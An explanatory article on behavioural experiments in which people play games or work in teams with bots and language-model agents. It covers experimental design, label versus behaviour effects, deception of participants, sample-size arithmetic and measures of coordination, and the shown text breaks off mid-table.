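# Behavioural experiments with mixed human-AI groups

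## What is a mixed human-AI group, and what does an experiment on one look like?

A mixed human-AI group has at least one person and at least one artificial agent, whose actions jointly affect the result. Examples include three people and a computer program that share a pot of money, a flight crew with software as the pilot, and a team of students with a chatbot that posts in their group chat. Researchers in sociology, economics, psychology and engineering assemble such groups, give them a shared task or a game with real money, and record what the people do, such as how much they give and whom they copy, trust or blame.

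An AI member is an artificial agent that acts inside the group. Many AI members are bots, programs that follow a fixed rule such as "always pay in everything". Newer experiments often use language-model agents, which run on a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT), so they can write messages and choose their own actions.

### Member or tool

Whether software is a member of a group or a tool depends little on how capable it is. A few lines of code that put 100 tokens into a common pot every round count as a member, because everybody's earnings depend on them. A far more capable model is a tool if one player asks it for advice privately in a browser and then acts alone.

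Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams. They treat interdependence, the degree to which each member's outcome depends on what the others do, as one thing that separates a team from simple tool use. They also criticise the usual definitions for giving researchers no practical way to tell a teammate from a tool. Their own sample supports this criticism, since in 18 of the studies the person's job was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation, which looks a lot like consulting a tool.

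In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) prefer to place AI systems on a spectrum, from static aids whose recommendations people can take or ignore to software that adjusts to its teammates and initiates actions. The AI in *Out of sync*, a classroom experiment by Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), is well towards the adaptive end. Seventeen student teams worked for several weeks with Alex Ivy, a language-model teammate that nobody had to prompt. A separate program monitored the chat and triggered a message when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or somebody fell silent. The platform limited Alex to roughly 30 per cent of the turns so that it would not crowd out the students.

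### What a third member adds

One person and one AI can depend on each other too, and most of the research is about such pairs. Of the 58 set-ups that Hughes and Habli counted, 34 had one person and one AI, and seven, the next most common kind, had two people and one AI. None had several people and several AIs. They searched for the phrase "human-AI team", so they probably missed much of the work on games with bots, where groups are larger. But Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe the same focus on pairs in research on cooperation.

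The tilt matters because some things can only happen among three or more, such as dropping one member and carrying on with the rest. Shirado and Christakis (2020) allowed this in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. In their experiment, 16 people played on a network, and in every round the software let a few of them cut a tie or make a new one. Those people knew whether the other person had just cooperated.

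Groups also have majorities, which can influence the answers their members give. In a classic type of experiment, people judge the length of lines after hearing the others' answers, and their own answers shift towards the group's even though the right one is obvious. *Who will you imitate?* (2025), a study of children and robots in an imitation game, reports that repeats of this experiment with robots in the group have produced contradictory results.

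People in a group cannot always tell who did what. Two players who learn the total in the pot can each subtract their own payment to find what the other paid, but four players cannot work out what each of the others paid. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) deliberately showed only the group total after each round to groups of three people and one bot, so that nobody could tell whether the bot or one of the humans had held back.

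A mixed group also includes relations between people. In a group of three people and one AI, three of the six pairs contain only people. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-machine social systems* that a machine can change a group's results because it acts differently from a person, because people treat it differently, or because its presence changes how people treat each other. Only an experiment with at least two people can detect the last effect.

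### Three research traditions

One tradition grew out of economic games on networks. Strangers play anonymously over the internet, each connected to a few others, and the experimenters add programmed players. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, did this with artificial players that gave either everything or nothing. The method allows large samples and close control. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, ran 230 sessions with 4,000 people. However, the players typically only make choices in the game, without talking to each other or having any relationship before or after it.

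Human-factors research, the branch of engineering psychology that studies people at work with machines, uses crews instead. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises experiments in which three crew members fly a simulated drone. A navigator supplies the flight plan, a pilot sets altitude and airspeed, and a photographer takes pictures of the targets. They communicate by text chat through a series of 40-minute missions (five in the first two experiments, ten in the third), and only the pilot may be artificial. In one experiment the pilot was a real program. In an earlier one, a participant played the "synthetic" pilot while the other two crew members believed they were dealing with software, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz design. The roles are far closer to real work than those in a token game,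 but large samples are harder to get, and that earlier experiment had 20 crews.

The third tradition studies teams that talk and that include a robot or a language-model agent. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) examined how a robot's behaviour affected conversation among the three people playing a collaborative game with it. Nixon and colleagues' study of student teams also belongs to this tradition. A language-model agent can do much more than a bot, so experimenters have less control over what it does, and no two teams receive quite the same messages from it.

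### Two basic games

In a coordination game, the players' interests agree and the difficulty is matching their actions. For example, drivers care little which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. In the 2017 experiment by Shirado and Christakis, players had to differ from their neighbours instead. Twenty players were connected in a network and each picked one of three colours. The group won when no two connected players had the same colour. Every network had at least six solutions.

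The game is hard because players see only their own neighbours. A group can reach a state in which a clash remains but no single player can improve matters by changing colour. To get out of that state, someone has to choose a colour that looks wrong given their neighbours' colours. Groups of people often fail at the game even though no player gains by letting the others down.

Cooperation is a different problem. It means bearing a personal cost that benefits the group, and the standard test is the public goods game. Players pay into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and everyone receives an equal share, whoever paid. Take the version that Mutzner and colleagues used, with four players, 100 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5. A player's earnings in one round are

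100 − own payment + (1.5 ÷ 4) × total paid in.

If all four pay in everything, the pot holds 400 tokens, grows to 600, and gives each player 150. If one player pays nothing, the pot holds 300, grows to 450, and returns 112.5 to everyone. The three who paid end with 112.5, and the one who did not has 212.5. The other cases follow in the same way, as long as each player pays all or nothing:

| Players who pay 100 | Each payer ends with | Each non-payer ends with |
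|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | – |
| 3 | 112.5 | 212.5 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| 0 | – | 100 |

A player who switches from paying to not paying gains 62.5 tokens whatever the others do, because each token paid in returns only 0.375 to its owner. But each token paid in returns 1.5 to the group, so if all four players follow their private interest and don't pay, each ends with 100 tokens instead of the 150 they could have had. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), a study of groups made up only of language-model agents, gives the general condition for this conflict between private and group interest: the multiplier must be above 1, and the multiplier divided by the number of players must be below 1.

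When one of the four players is a bot that never pays, the three people do best as a group if they all pay, which leaves each with 112.5. If the bot always pays, each person ends with 137.5 even if none of them pays. The bot's rule changes what the group can earn and the totals its members see, but each person still gains 62.5 by holding back, as they would without a bot.

### From a game to an experiment

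A game becomes an experiment when researchers run it under two or more conditions and assign participants to them at random. Random assignment makes the participants in each condition alike on average in everything else, such as age, generosity or experience with AI, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance must come from the condition. The procedure is simple with pairs. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) sent each arriving participant at random to a queue for a human partner or a queue for an AI partner.

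Members of a group influence one another, so 16 people in one network do not give 16 independent observations, and the effective sample size is the number of groups. Nixon and colleagues randomly assigned students to teams and teams to one of two versions of the agent, and they analysed the data as 17 teams rather than 48 students. The 2020 network study by Shirado and Christakis had 1,024 participants but 64 groups, only eight per condition. Dropouts also lose more data in group experiments. In the four-player game of Mutzner and colleagues, one person leaving ended the session for the whole group, and 246 of the 310 people who began finished the ten rounds.

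To learn what an AI member changes, researchers need an all-human control, in which groups of people do the same task without one. In 2017 Shirado and Christakis ran 30 all-human sessions and 20 sessions for each kind of bot. Three bots replaced three people, so the network still had 20 players. In 2020 they instead added 16 bots to a group of 16 people. An all-human control alone could not separate the effect of the bots' special strategy from the effect of having extra players, so they also ran sessions in which the added bots just cooperated or copied their neighbour's last move.

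Many studies have no all-human control. Every group in the four-player game contained a bot, and every student team included Alex Ivy. Researchers can use these designs to compare two labels or two kinds of agent, but not to find out whether a group would have done better with only people.

Most of the games pay players by results, so a generous choice costs them real money. The colour game paid a $2 show-up fee plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as time passed, according to the paper's supplementary information. In the 2020 network game, cooperating cost five cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour ten. The sums can be very small. Mutzner and colleagues paid £1 for 1,500 tokens, on top of a fixed hourly rate, so a player who paid nothing in a round gained 62.5 tokens, or about four pence. The drone crews, by contrast, earned a flat $10 an hour.

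### How to read the numbers

An effect size is the difference a condition makes, in units a reader can judge, such as tokens or seconds. Researchers often convert it into standard deviations, which measure how widely participants differ from one another even under the same condition. A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value.

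In the four-player game, the fourth player was always a bot, but Mutzner and colleagues told some groups that it was human and others that it was an AI. Groups told it was an AI contributed 0.40 tokens less per person, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. The interval includes zero, so the data show no clear difference.

An interval that includes zero is weak evidence of no difference, since a tiny study would have a very wide interval that also includes zero. So the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole interval lies within a range of differences too small to matter. They set that range at 5 tokens in either direction, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the interval fits inside it.

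The researchers did not include the limit of 5 tokens in the plan they registered before collecting data. Their statistical model also has a term for each participant but none for each group, although the three people in a group saw the same totals. Accounting for this would probably make the interval somewhat wider.

### The choices behind a study

What researchers record depends heavily on their research tradition. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 human-AI teaming studies, which most often examined performance, followed by trust. Software now lets researchers record much more detail. The platform described in *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) can put any number of people and AI agents into one live session, and it logs every chat message with its time, every keystroke in a shared document, and every decision to hand over work. Most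 of the studies that Ju and Aral list from the platform so far used pairs.

Any experiment on a mixed group requires four design choices, and studies that make them differently may not measure the same effect.

| Choice | Common options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is artificial | A bot in a person's place; bots on top of the people; a language-model agent; a hidden person who plays the software | Three bots replace three of 20 players (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) |
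| What the people are told | Nothing about bots; which members are bots; a false label | The same bot carries the label "human" or "AI" (Mutzner and colleagues) |
| What the agent does | Follows a fixed rule; responds to the others' moves; writes messages when a trigger fires | Alex Ivy posts when a member falls silent (Nixon and colleagues) |
| What is recorded | Choices and earnings; time to a solution; messages and edits; ratings of trust, fairness or blame | Chat, keystrokes and delegation (Ju and Aral) |

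## How can an experiment separate what an AI does from the fact that it is called an AI?

Suppose a researcher compares groups of four people with groups of three people and one AI, and everyone knows which members are people and which are AIs. The people in the mixed groups pay more into the common pot. They may be following the example of an AI that paid in generously, or they may play differently because they know that one member is a machine. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the groups differ both in what the fourth member does and in what the others believe it to be.

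Researchers therefore try to estimate two separate effects. The label effect is the change in people's behaviour that comes from being told that a member is an AI, when its conduct stays the same. The behaviour effect is the change that comes from what the AI does, when the label stays the same. Estimating both takes four kinds of group. The numbers in this table are invented, and show the average contribution, out of 100 tokens, of the three people who play with the fourth member:

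| Fourth member's conduct | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| AI | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Behaviour effect | +10 | +14 | |

The researcher in the opening example sees only two of these cells, the person known to be a person (60) and the AI known to be an AI (66). The apparent mild benefit of 6 combines two opposing effects. On average, the AI's conduct raises contributions by 12 and the label lowers them by 6. With a slightly less generous AI, the two effects would cancel, and the researcher might conclude that an AI member makes no difference.

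The loss from the label is also twice as large when a person is behind it (8 tokens) as when the AI is (4 tokens). Statisticians call this an interaction, so a label effect measured with one kind of conduct may not carry over to another. With equal numbers of groups in the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average label effect, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many groups.

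### The full design in practice

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested all four combinations of actual and stated partner, though in pairs rather than groups. Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. About half played with a person and half with a bot running a learning algorithm called S++. In each half, the experimenters told some participants the truth about their partner and told others the opposite.

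People cooperated in 46 per cent of decisions with bots and 41 per cent with humans. As in the invented table, the bot's conduct raised cooperation and the label lowered it. Believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, and the bot drew more cooperation than a human partner only when people thought it was human.

Conduct is hard to hold constant over 50 rounds because S++ adjusts to its partner. The researchers tracked the payoff that the algorithm expected, which started at the value of mutual cooperation and fell as people defected. It fell further for correctly labelled bots, because people defected on them more. The two sets of bots ran the same program, but after a while they were probably making different moves, so some of the later label effect may be a reaction to those moves. This is less of a problem in the early rounds. In round 1 there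 was no clear difference, but in rounds 2 and 3 people cooperated less with a supposed bot even after controlling for the partner's earlier moves. A bot that always contributes everything, whatever the others do, avoids the problem.

### Designs that fill only part of the table

Most experiments with groups fill two or three cells, and some questions stay out of their reach.

One option is to label human players as AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) did this with groups of three people who bargained over 12 points. Players saw a label on each opponent but did not know their own, so those labelled AI had no reason to start playing like a machine. This design isolates the effect of the label when the behaviour is human. It does not show what would happen with a real AI, which might bargain quite differently.

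A Wizard of Oz design, like the drone experiment with a pretend synthetic pilot, also puts a person behind the AI label, but that person knows they are playing an AI. They may write curt messages or skip the small talk, so their behaviour changes along with the label. The method does let researchers study teamwork with a machine nobody has built yet, which mattered more before language models could hold a conversation.

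The opposite approach is to call a bot human, as Mutzner and colleagues did in some of their groups. They also varied the bots' conduct. One kind contributed everything, one contributed nothing, and one matched the group's average from the previous round. The labelled players were always bots, called either human or AI, so the experiment can measure the effect of the label but can't compare a bot's conduct with a person's.

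Researchers can also avoid telling participants that some players are AI. Shirado and Christakis did not tell the players in their main 2017 colour game that three of the 20 were bots. Comparing these groups with all-human groups measures the effect of the bots' behaviour, as long as nobody guesses that bots are playing. They also ran 20 extra sessions in which the same kind of bot carried a visible "B". Comparing the labelled and unlabelled sessions gives an estimate of the label's effect. The label made no statistically significant difference to how fast groups solved the game.

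Keeping an AI hidden in conversation is harder. *Who are you?* (2026) placed an undisclosed AI in a game about impersonating a particular person. The researchers ran an ordinary round before the main one solely to keep participants from becoming suspicious. A facilitator watched each AI session live and could stop the session if the AI leaked private information about someone else.

A milder option is to tell participants that some members are AIs but not which ones. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 20 choose repeatedly between two roads that slow down as they fill up. In the 24 mixed groups, 5, 10 or 15 of the members were language-model agents. The researchers told people that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many or which ones.

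This statement is true, and it doesn't let anyone single out a particular AI to favour or punish. But everyone hears the same statement, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the label. People also badly misjudged the share of agents in their group. When agents held 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the seats, people's estimates averaged 63, 67 and 69 per cent. Such similar beliefs can hardly explain large differences in behaviour between the three kinds of group, so the agents' actions are the more likely cause.

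### Adding an agent or replacing a person

An AI can join a group as an extra member or take somebody's place, and the two cases need different controls. With a group of four people as the starting point, three comparisons are possible:

| Comparison | What it answers |
|---|---|
| Four people and an AI, against four people | Does the group do better with an AI as an extra member? |
| Four people and an AI, against five people | Does it matter whether the extra member is an AI or a person? |
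| Three people and an AI, against four people | What changes when an AI takes one person's place? |

Adding a player can change the game's incentives. In the four-player public goods game, each token a player contributed returned 0.375 to that player. With a fifth player and the same multiplier, it would return 0.30. Giving would then cost more, and people may give less for that reason alone, whether the fifth player is a human or an AI.

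Replacing people with agents keeps the group's size fixed, as in Ju and Aral's advertising experiment with pairs, but it can make the group average misleading. If three people pay 40 tokens each and a bot pays 100, the average is 55, although no person has become more generous. Researchers who want to know how people react have to leave out the bot's payments. Each additional agent also removes a person. In the road game of Ezaki and colleagues, the groups with 15 agents had only five people, so researchers cannot separate the effect of more agents from that of fewer people.

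### Deception

Calling a person an AI, or a bot a person, means lying to participants. Psychologists tolerate this more than economists do, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that use deception. The objection is partly ethical and partly practical. If people learn that experimenters lie, they may stop believing instructions in later studies, including those run by researchers who never deceived anyone.

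In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested the practical worry by deceiving some participants, telling them so, and observing what they did afterwards. The deception affected who came back for later experiments and, to some extent, how they played.

Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) had more than 600 people play standard money games without deceiving anyone, according to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*. Players who suspected a trick behaved much the same as those who did not, and a follow-up analysis found "no effect" over 30 times more likely than an effect. This is reassuring about participant pools in general, but less so about label experiments. Someone who doubts that the "AI" is an AI has not really received the treatment, whereas a suspicious player in an ordinary money game still faces the same payoffs.

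Many economists distinguish between telling participants something false and leaving something out, a standard that permits hidden bots but rules out false labels. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* argues that the practical case against deception applies to both, since misleading people by implication can also damage the trust that later researchers need. This objection seems especially strong for hidden AI members, because people in an online group will usually assume the others are human.

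### Checking what participants believed

Researchers use a manipulation check to test whether participants can report what they were told, and a suspicion check to test whether they believed it. Godazgar and colleagues had players identify their opponents' labels before the first round and again after the last, and excluded the 84 who answered incorrectly the second time. They also asked players whether they had doubted that the opponents shown as AI really were AI systems. Of the 2,227 who answered, 204 (9.2 per cent) said yes.

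In the public goods game of Mutzner and colleagues, 44 of 236 people (18.6 per cent) reported doubts about who was in their group. Disbelief reduces the measured effect of a label. For example, if a fifth of participants ignored the label and the rest changed their contributions by 5 tokens, the average change would be 4 tokens.

Excluding participants who doubt the label can bias the comparison between conditions. For example, a bot that pays exactly the same amount every round may raise more suspicion when it is labelled human than when it is labelled AI. Excluding the doubters would then remove different kinds of people from the two conditions, and random assignment would no longer make them comparable. Mutzner and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis and ran a second one without the doubters, which was less precise but led to the same conclusion.

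The suspicion question has to come before the debriefing, the explanation that participants receive at the end, because afterwards everyone knows the answer. *Who are you?* followed that order and used a scripted debriefing to disclose the AI. A debriefing should correct every false belief that the study created. Godazgar and colleagues told participants that every player had been human and that no artificial agent had made any decision. They did not need to correct anything about the payment rule, because they had not misled anyone about it. Participants who quit early never see the debriefing, and may go on believing that an AI cheated them unless the researchers contact them in some other way.

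### Why 240 people can count as 150

Because groupmates influence one another, three people from the same group provide less information than three people from different groups, though usually more than one person. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much information is lost. It is the share of the total variation between people that comes from differences between groups, so it is 0 when groupmates are no more alike than strangers and 1 when they are identical.

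When whole groups receive the same treatment, the loss of information is the design effect, where *m* is the number of people per group:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If an experiment puts 240 people in groups of three and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The 80 groups then provide about as much information as 240 ÷ 1.6 = 150 independent participants. With the same ρ and groups of 20, the design effect is 6.7, and the 240 people are equivalent to about 36 independent participants.

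Mutzner and colleagues describe their sample as roughly 40 independent observations for each combination of label and bot strategy, but these are individual people who came from only 13 or 14 groups per combination. They also report an intraclass correlation of 0.34 from their statistical model. This figure can't be used in the formula because it measures how similar one person's decisions are from round to round, rather than how similar groupmates are to each other.

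The same arithmetic matters before a study starts, when researchers choose a sample large enough to give them a good chance, called power, of detecting the effect they care about. Godazgar and colleagues planned for 2,000 people but counted them as about 666 groups, which gave them 90 per cent power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Their labels also differed within groups, so the simple formula does not apply, and they adjusted the standard errors for group membership instead.

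Even groups may not be independent of each other. Ezaki and colleagues organised their 24 mixed groups into eight blocks, each with one group of every composition. In all eight blocks, traffic became more lopsided as the number of agents rose. If agents had no effect, each block would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight going this way would be 1 in 256 (2⁸). That would be strong evidence if the blocks were independent, but some shared a recruitment window, and people who sign up on the same evening may have things in common. When the researchers treated linked blocks as single units, the probability rose to 1 in 16 under one way of linking them and 1 in 4 under another. Every unit still showed the same trend in both cases, but there were too few units left to produce a small probability.

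### When one person leaves

When one dropout ends the session for a whole group, losses grow quickly with group size. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of leaving, a group of three stays complete 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), and a group of 17 only 17 per cent of the time. In the bargaining experiment, 233 people who had passed the earlier checks did not complete all ten rounds, 149 of them because they had to stop when a groupmate left.

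The bigger danger is that dropouts bias the results. Suppose a bot that never pays in drives impatient people away. Their groups end when they leave, so the remaining groups in that condition contain unusually patient people, and the bot looks less harmful than it is. Researchers can check for this by reporting dropouts separately for each condition. Godazgar and colleagues report only the totals, so the label may have influenced who stayed.

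Another option is to let the group continue when somebody leaves. In the road game, a player who ran out of time kept the previous road, and after three timeouts in a row the software repeated that choice until the end. This saved every group in which somebody left, and the software made only about 1 per cent of the decisions in the mixed groups. However, an absent person then behaves much like a bot with a fixed rule, which is a drawback in a study of how people differ from bots.

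Screening people early also helps. Mutzner and colleagues gave the comprehension test before they formed groups, so excluding a person who failed it did not force them to exclude anyone else.

### Platforms

Live group experiments need software that assembles players, keeps their screens in step and records every move. Almaatouq, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Empirica*, describe a trade-off between tools that are easy to use and tools that can do anything. Four platforms show the range:

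| Platform | What the researcher needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| oTree | Considerable programming skill | Economic games with custom rules, such as the 2026 bargaining and public goods experiments |
| Breadboard | A simple scripting language | Network games within a limited set of screen designs, such as the 2017 colour game |
| Empirica | Basic JavaScript | Real-time games with programmed players and almost any screen design |
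| Deliberate Lab | No code for standard designs | Live group chat in which language models take part or moderate |

Empirica holds arriving players in a virtual lobby until there are enough to start. Researchers choose in advance whether the group carries on, the session ends, or a custom rule applies when a player's connection fails. They can also have bots play through the whole experiment beforehand to find faults. Houghton tested a detective game this way, which was designed for teams of 20, with up to 320 people online at once.

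Deliberate Lab came later and treats language-model agents as ordinary participants. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate Lab*, report that early versions of these agents answered nearly every chat message, that some made puns on pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Bear", and that faster models replied so quickly that they dominated the conversation. The developers therefore added a typing delay, which researchers can set in words per minute. The delay also helps hide which members are AI, since a long, polished reply after one second would give the agent away.

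The platform also lets researchers replace an unresponsive participant and change an agent's instructions while a session is running. Changing the instructions is useful in a pilot, but in the real experiment it would mean that groups in the same condition interacted with different agents.

### Scripted bots and language-model agents

A scripted bot is easy to reproduce. A rule such as "pay in the group's average from the previous round" describes it completely, so a researcher can program the same bot ten years later. The experimenter can also change one part of the rule and keep everything else the same. But the bot cannot argue, apologise or explain itself, which is much of what people in real teams respond to.

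Language-model agents can do these things, but their behaviour is harder to reproduce. Ezaki and colleagues recorded the model snapshot they used (GPT-5.4 mini, dated 17 March 2026), its settings and the full text of its instructions. Rerunning the program with the same starting conditions still recreates only the set-up, not the agents' exact choices, because the company's model draws its answers partly at random.

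Small changes in wording can also matter. Groups made up only of agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before. With the tip alone, the average trip took 64 minutes, close to the 60 minutes of a perfectly even split. Adding a one-sentence warning that other drivers might follow the tip raised the average to 95 minutes, because nearly all the agents crowded onto the other road. With the warning phrased differently, the average was 83 minutes.

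The model version made a difference of similar size. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged 92 minutes at its default setting with the tip alone. A researcher who repeated the study with this model could report that the tip causes traffic jams, while the original study found that it nearly prevents them. These groups contained no people, but experiments with mixed groups face the same difficulty because the behaviour effect depends on which model is playing. To check whether the original snapshot's behaviour had drifted, Ezaki and colleagues reran the warning condition with it about four weeks later and found no sign of drift. This check is possible only while the company still offers the old model.

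## How are coordination and cooperation measured in a mixed group?

The simplest measure of coordination is the share of groups that reach their goal. In the colour game, 20 of the 30 all-human groups removed every clash within the five minutes allowed. A group that finishes in ten seconds counts the same as one that takes 290, so researchers also record the time to a solution.

Shirado and Christakis also tracked the number of remaining clashes, and separately counted those that neither of the two players could fix alone.

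When groups make something, such as advertisements, researchers can measure output per person. Suppose two people write ten advertisements in an hour, and one person with an AI writes eight. The mixed pair produces less in total but more per person, eight advertisements compared with five. This measure leaves out the cost of running the AI.

### Groups that never finish

If a group has not finished after 300 seconds, its solution time is censored, meaning researchers know only that it would have needed longer. Dropping these groups can reverse which groups appear faster. In 20 sessions of the 2017 experiment, three bots sat at random places in the network and always moved to the colour least common among their neighbours. Only nine of these 20 groups finished, so their median time was over 300 seconds, compared with 232.4 seconds for all-human groups. Among only the groups that finished,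 the median was 129.2 seconds with these bots and 155.2 seconds without any, which makes the bots appear to help.

A survival curve avoids the problem by showing the share of groups still unsolved at each moment. These figures come from the session times that Shirado and Christakis published:

| Time | All-human groups still unsolved | Groups with these bots still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 83% | 80% |
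| 200 seconds | 60% | 65% |
| 300 seconds | 33% | 55% |

The log-rank test compares two whole curves. Each time a group finishes, it compares the number of finishes in each condition with the number expected if all the unfinished groups were equally likely to finish. Here the p-value was 0.26, so the gap could easily be due to chance, although the test is less able to detect a difference when curves cross, as these do.

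Chance differences between the networks may also explain part of the gap, since some had only six solutions and others had thousands. A Cox model can adjust for this. It estimates a hazard ratio, where a ratio of 2 means that an unfinished group is twice as likely to finish in the next moment as a comparable group in the other condition. When Shirado and Christakis added the number of solutions to the model, the p-value for these bots rose from 0.28 to 0.65.

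### Better than people, or better than both?

Two measures compare a team's result with what its parts achieve separately:

augmentation = team − people alone

synergy = team − the better of people alone and AI alone

Suppose people score 60 alone, the AI scores 75 alone and the team scores 70. Augmentation is +10 because the team did better than the people alone, and synergy is −5 because the team did worse than the AI alone.

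*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two cases from one experiment with individuals. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Augmentation, the gain over people alone, was therefore 14 points, and synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was −4. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, so both measures were +9.

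To compare studies that use different scores, researchers calculate Hedges' *g*, which is each difference divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Few studies test the AI on its own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 estimates of augmentation but could calculate synergy for only 171 of them. They found that, on average, augmentation was positive and synergy was negative.

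Negative synergy doesn't always mean the team was a mistake, because law or safety may require a person to take part. In those cases, augmentation is the more useful measure. Synergy estimates are also slightly too low when people and AI perform about equally well, because the group is compared with whichever happened to score higher in the experiment. Some AI members, such as an agent that brings quiet students into a discussion, have no solo score.

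With a group, researchers also have to decide what "people alone" means. For example, one person might score 60, three people 66, four people 71, and three people with an AI 70. The mixed group beats the single person by 10 points, but most of that gain comes from working in a group. Augmentation, the gain over the same three people without the AI, is 4 points. The mixed group also scores one point lower than four people, which researchers can find only if they include an all-human control group of equal size.

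Gonzalez and colleagues set a similar standard, which they call complementarity. A group of people and AI meets it when neither a human team nor an AI team could do better.

### Who acts after whom

Process measures record how members work together and can reveal differences that the final score misses. For example, good crews "push" information (offer it before anyone asks) more than they "pull" it (ask for it). *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review, describes drone crews that included an artificial member and performed as well as crews of human novices, but pushed less information.

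Studies may use terms such as "team performance" or "coordination" without measuring any coordination among people. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) examined how studies describe their outcomes and found such terms in 14 of 27 records with one person and one AI. One example is an experiment in which doctors reviewed endoscopy videos with and without AI support. It provides evidence about taking advice, but none about how doctors coordinate with each other.

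The most basic process measures are turn-taking (who speaks and who speaks next) and the timing of actions. In the colour game, Shirado and Christakis used timing to calculate how often players chose a colour that created more clashes. They had timed 142 people in a preliminary test and took 1.5 seconds as the typical decision time. A player who spends 60 seconds on the best available colour therefore has 40 opportunities to make a bad choice, and two bad choices give a rate of 5 per cent. The average rate in all-human groups was about 4 per cent.

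The researchers made the bots act every 1.5 seconds as well. An AI member that moved ten times as fast could gain influence simply by acting more often.

Recurrence analysis looks for patterns that repeat over time. Its two-person version, cross-recurrence, can show who follows whom. Here is an invented example:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | green | green | orange | purple | purple | green |
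| Bot | purple | green | green | orange | purple | purple |

The bot is following Ana. Its choice of colour matches her choice from the round before in all five possible cases, while her choice never matches the bot's from the round before. Comparing only choices made in the same round would make coordination look weak, because those match in just two of the six rounds. The full method compares every round of one player with every round of the other, and the share of matches is the recurrence rate (here 13 of 36). *Cross-Recurrence Quantification Analysis of Categorical and Continuous Time Series* (2013) argues for spreading averages out over time in this way and introduces software for the method.

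People may not notice the coordination that the method detects. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which two people's postures matched more when they talked to each other than when each talked to someone else, although the participants were unaware of the matching.

Researchers also apply recurrence analysis to a whole group by coding each action and studying the sequence. *Comparing aggregated and nonlinear measures of coordinative behaviors*, a study of first-aid groups, uses three measures. The recurrence rate is high when the same person keeps doing the same thing, such as giving orders. Determinism is high when the group repeatedly acts in the same order, and entropy is high when the group has many different recurring sequences.

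None of these numbers is good or bad in itself. In *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, fog in the game made teams talk more and fall into more routine patterns, probably because they could see less. One member following another also doesn't prove influence, since both may be reacting to the same event at different speeds. Researchers can test a bot's influence directly by changing what it does and watching whether the people change too.

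### Measuring a conversation

Dowell, Nixon and Graesser (2018), in *Group Communication Analysis*, developed a way to measure each member's part in a text chat without anyone having to code the messages by hand. The software turns every message into a list of numbers, based on which words tend to occur in the same texts. Two messages about the same subject get similar lists. The method produces six scores for each member:

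| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Participation | The member's share of the messages, minus an equal share |
| Responsivity | How closely the member's messages resemble the others' recent messages |
| Social impact | How closely the others' next messages resemble the member's |
| Internal cohesion | How closely the member's messages resemble their own recent ones |
| Newness | How much of the content has not come up in the chat before, from anyone |
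| Communication density | The amount of meaning per word |

Suppose Ana, Ben and an AI must rank supplies after a crash on the moon. Ana writes, "Oxygen should go first." The AI answers, "Yes, oxygen should go first." Ben asks whether the essay is due on Monday, and the AI adds, "So we agree that oxygen goes first." The AI has written two of the four messages, which is more than an equal share of one third.

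| Member | Participation | Responsivity | Newness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/4 − 1/3 = −0.08 | 0, as nobody wrote before her | High |
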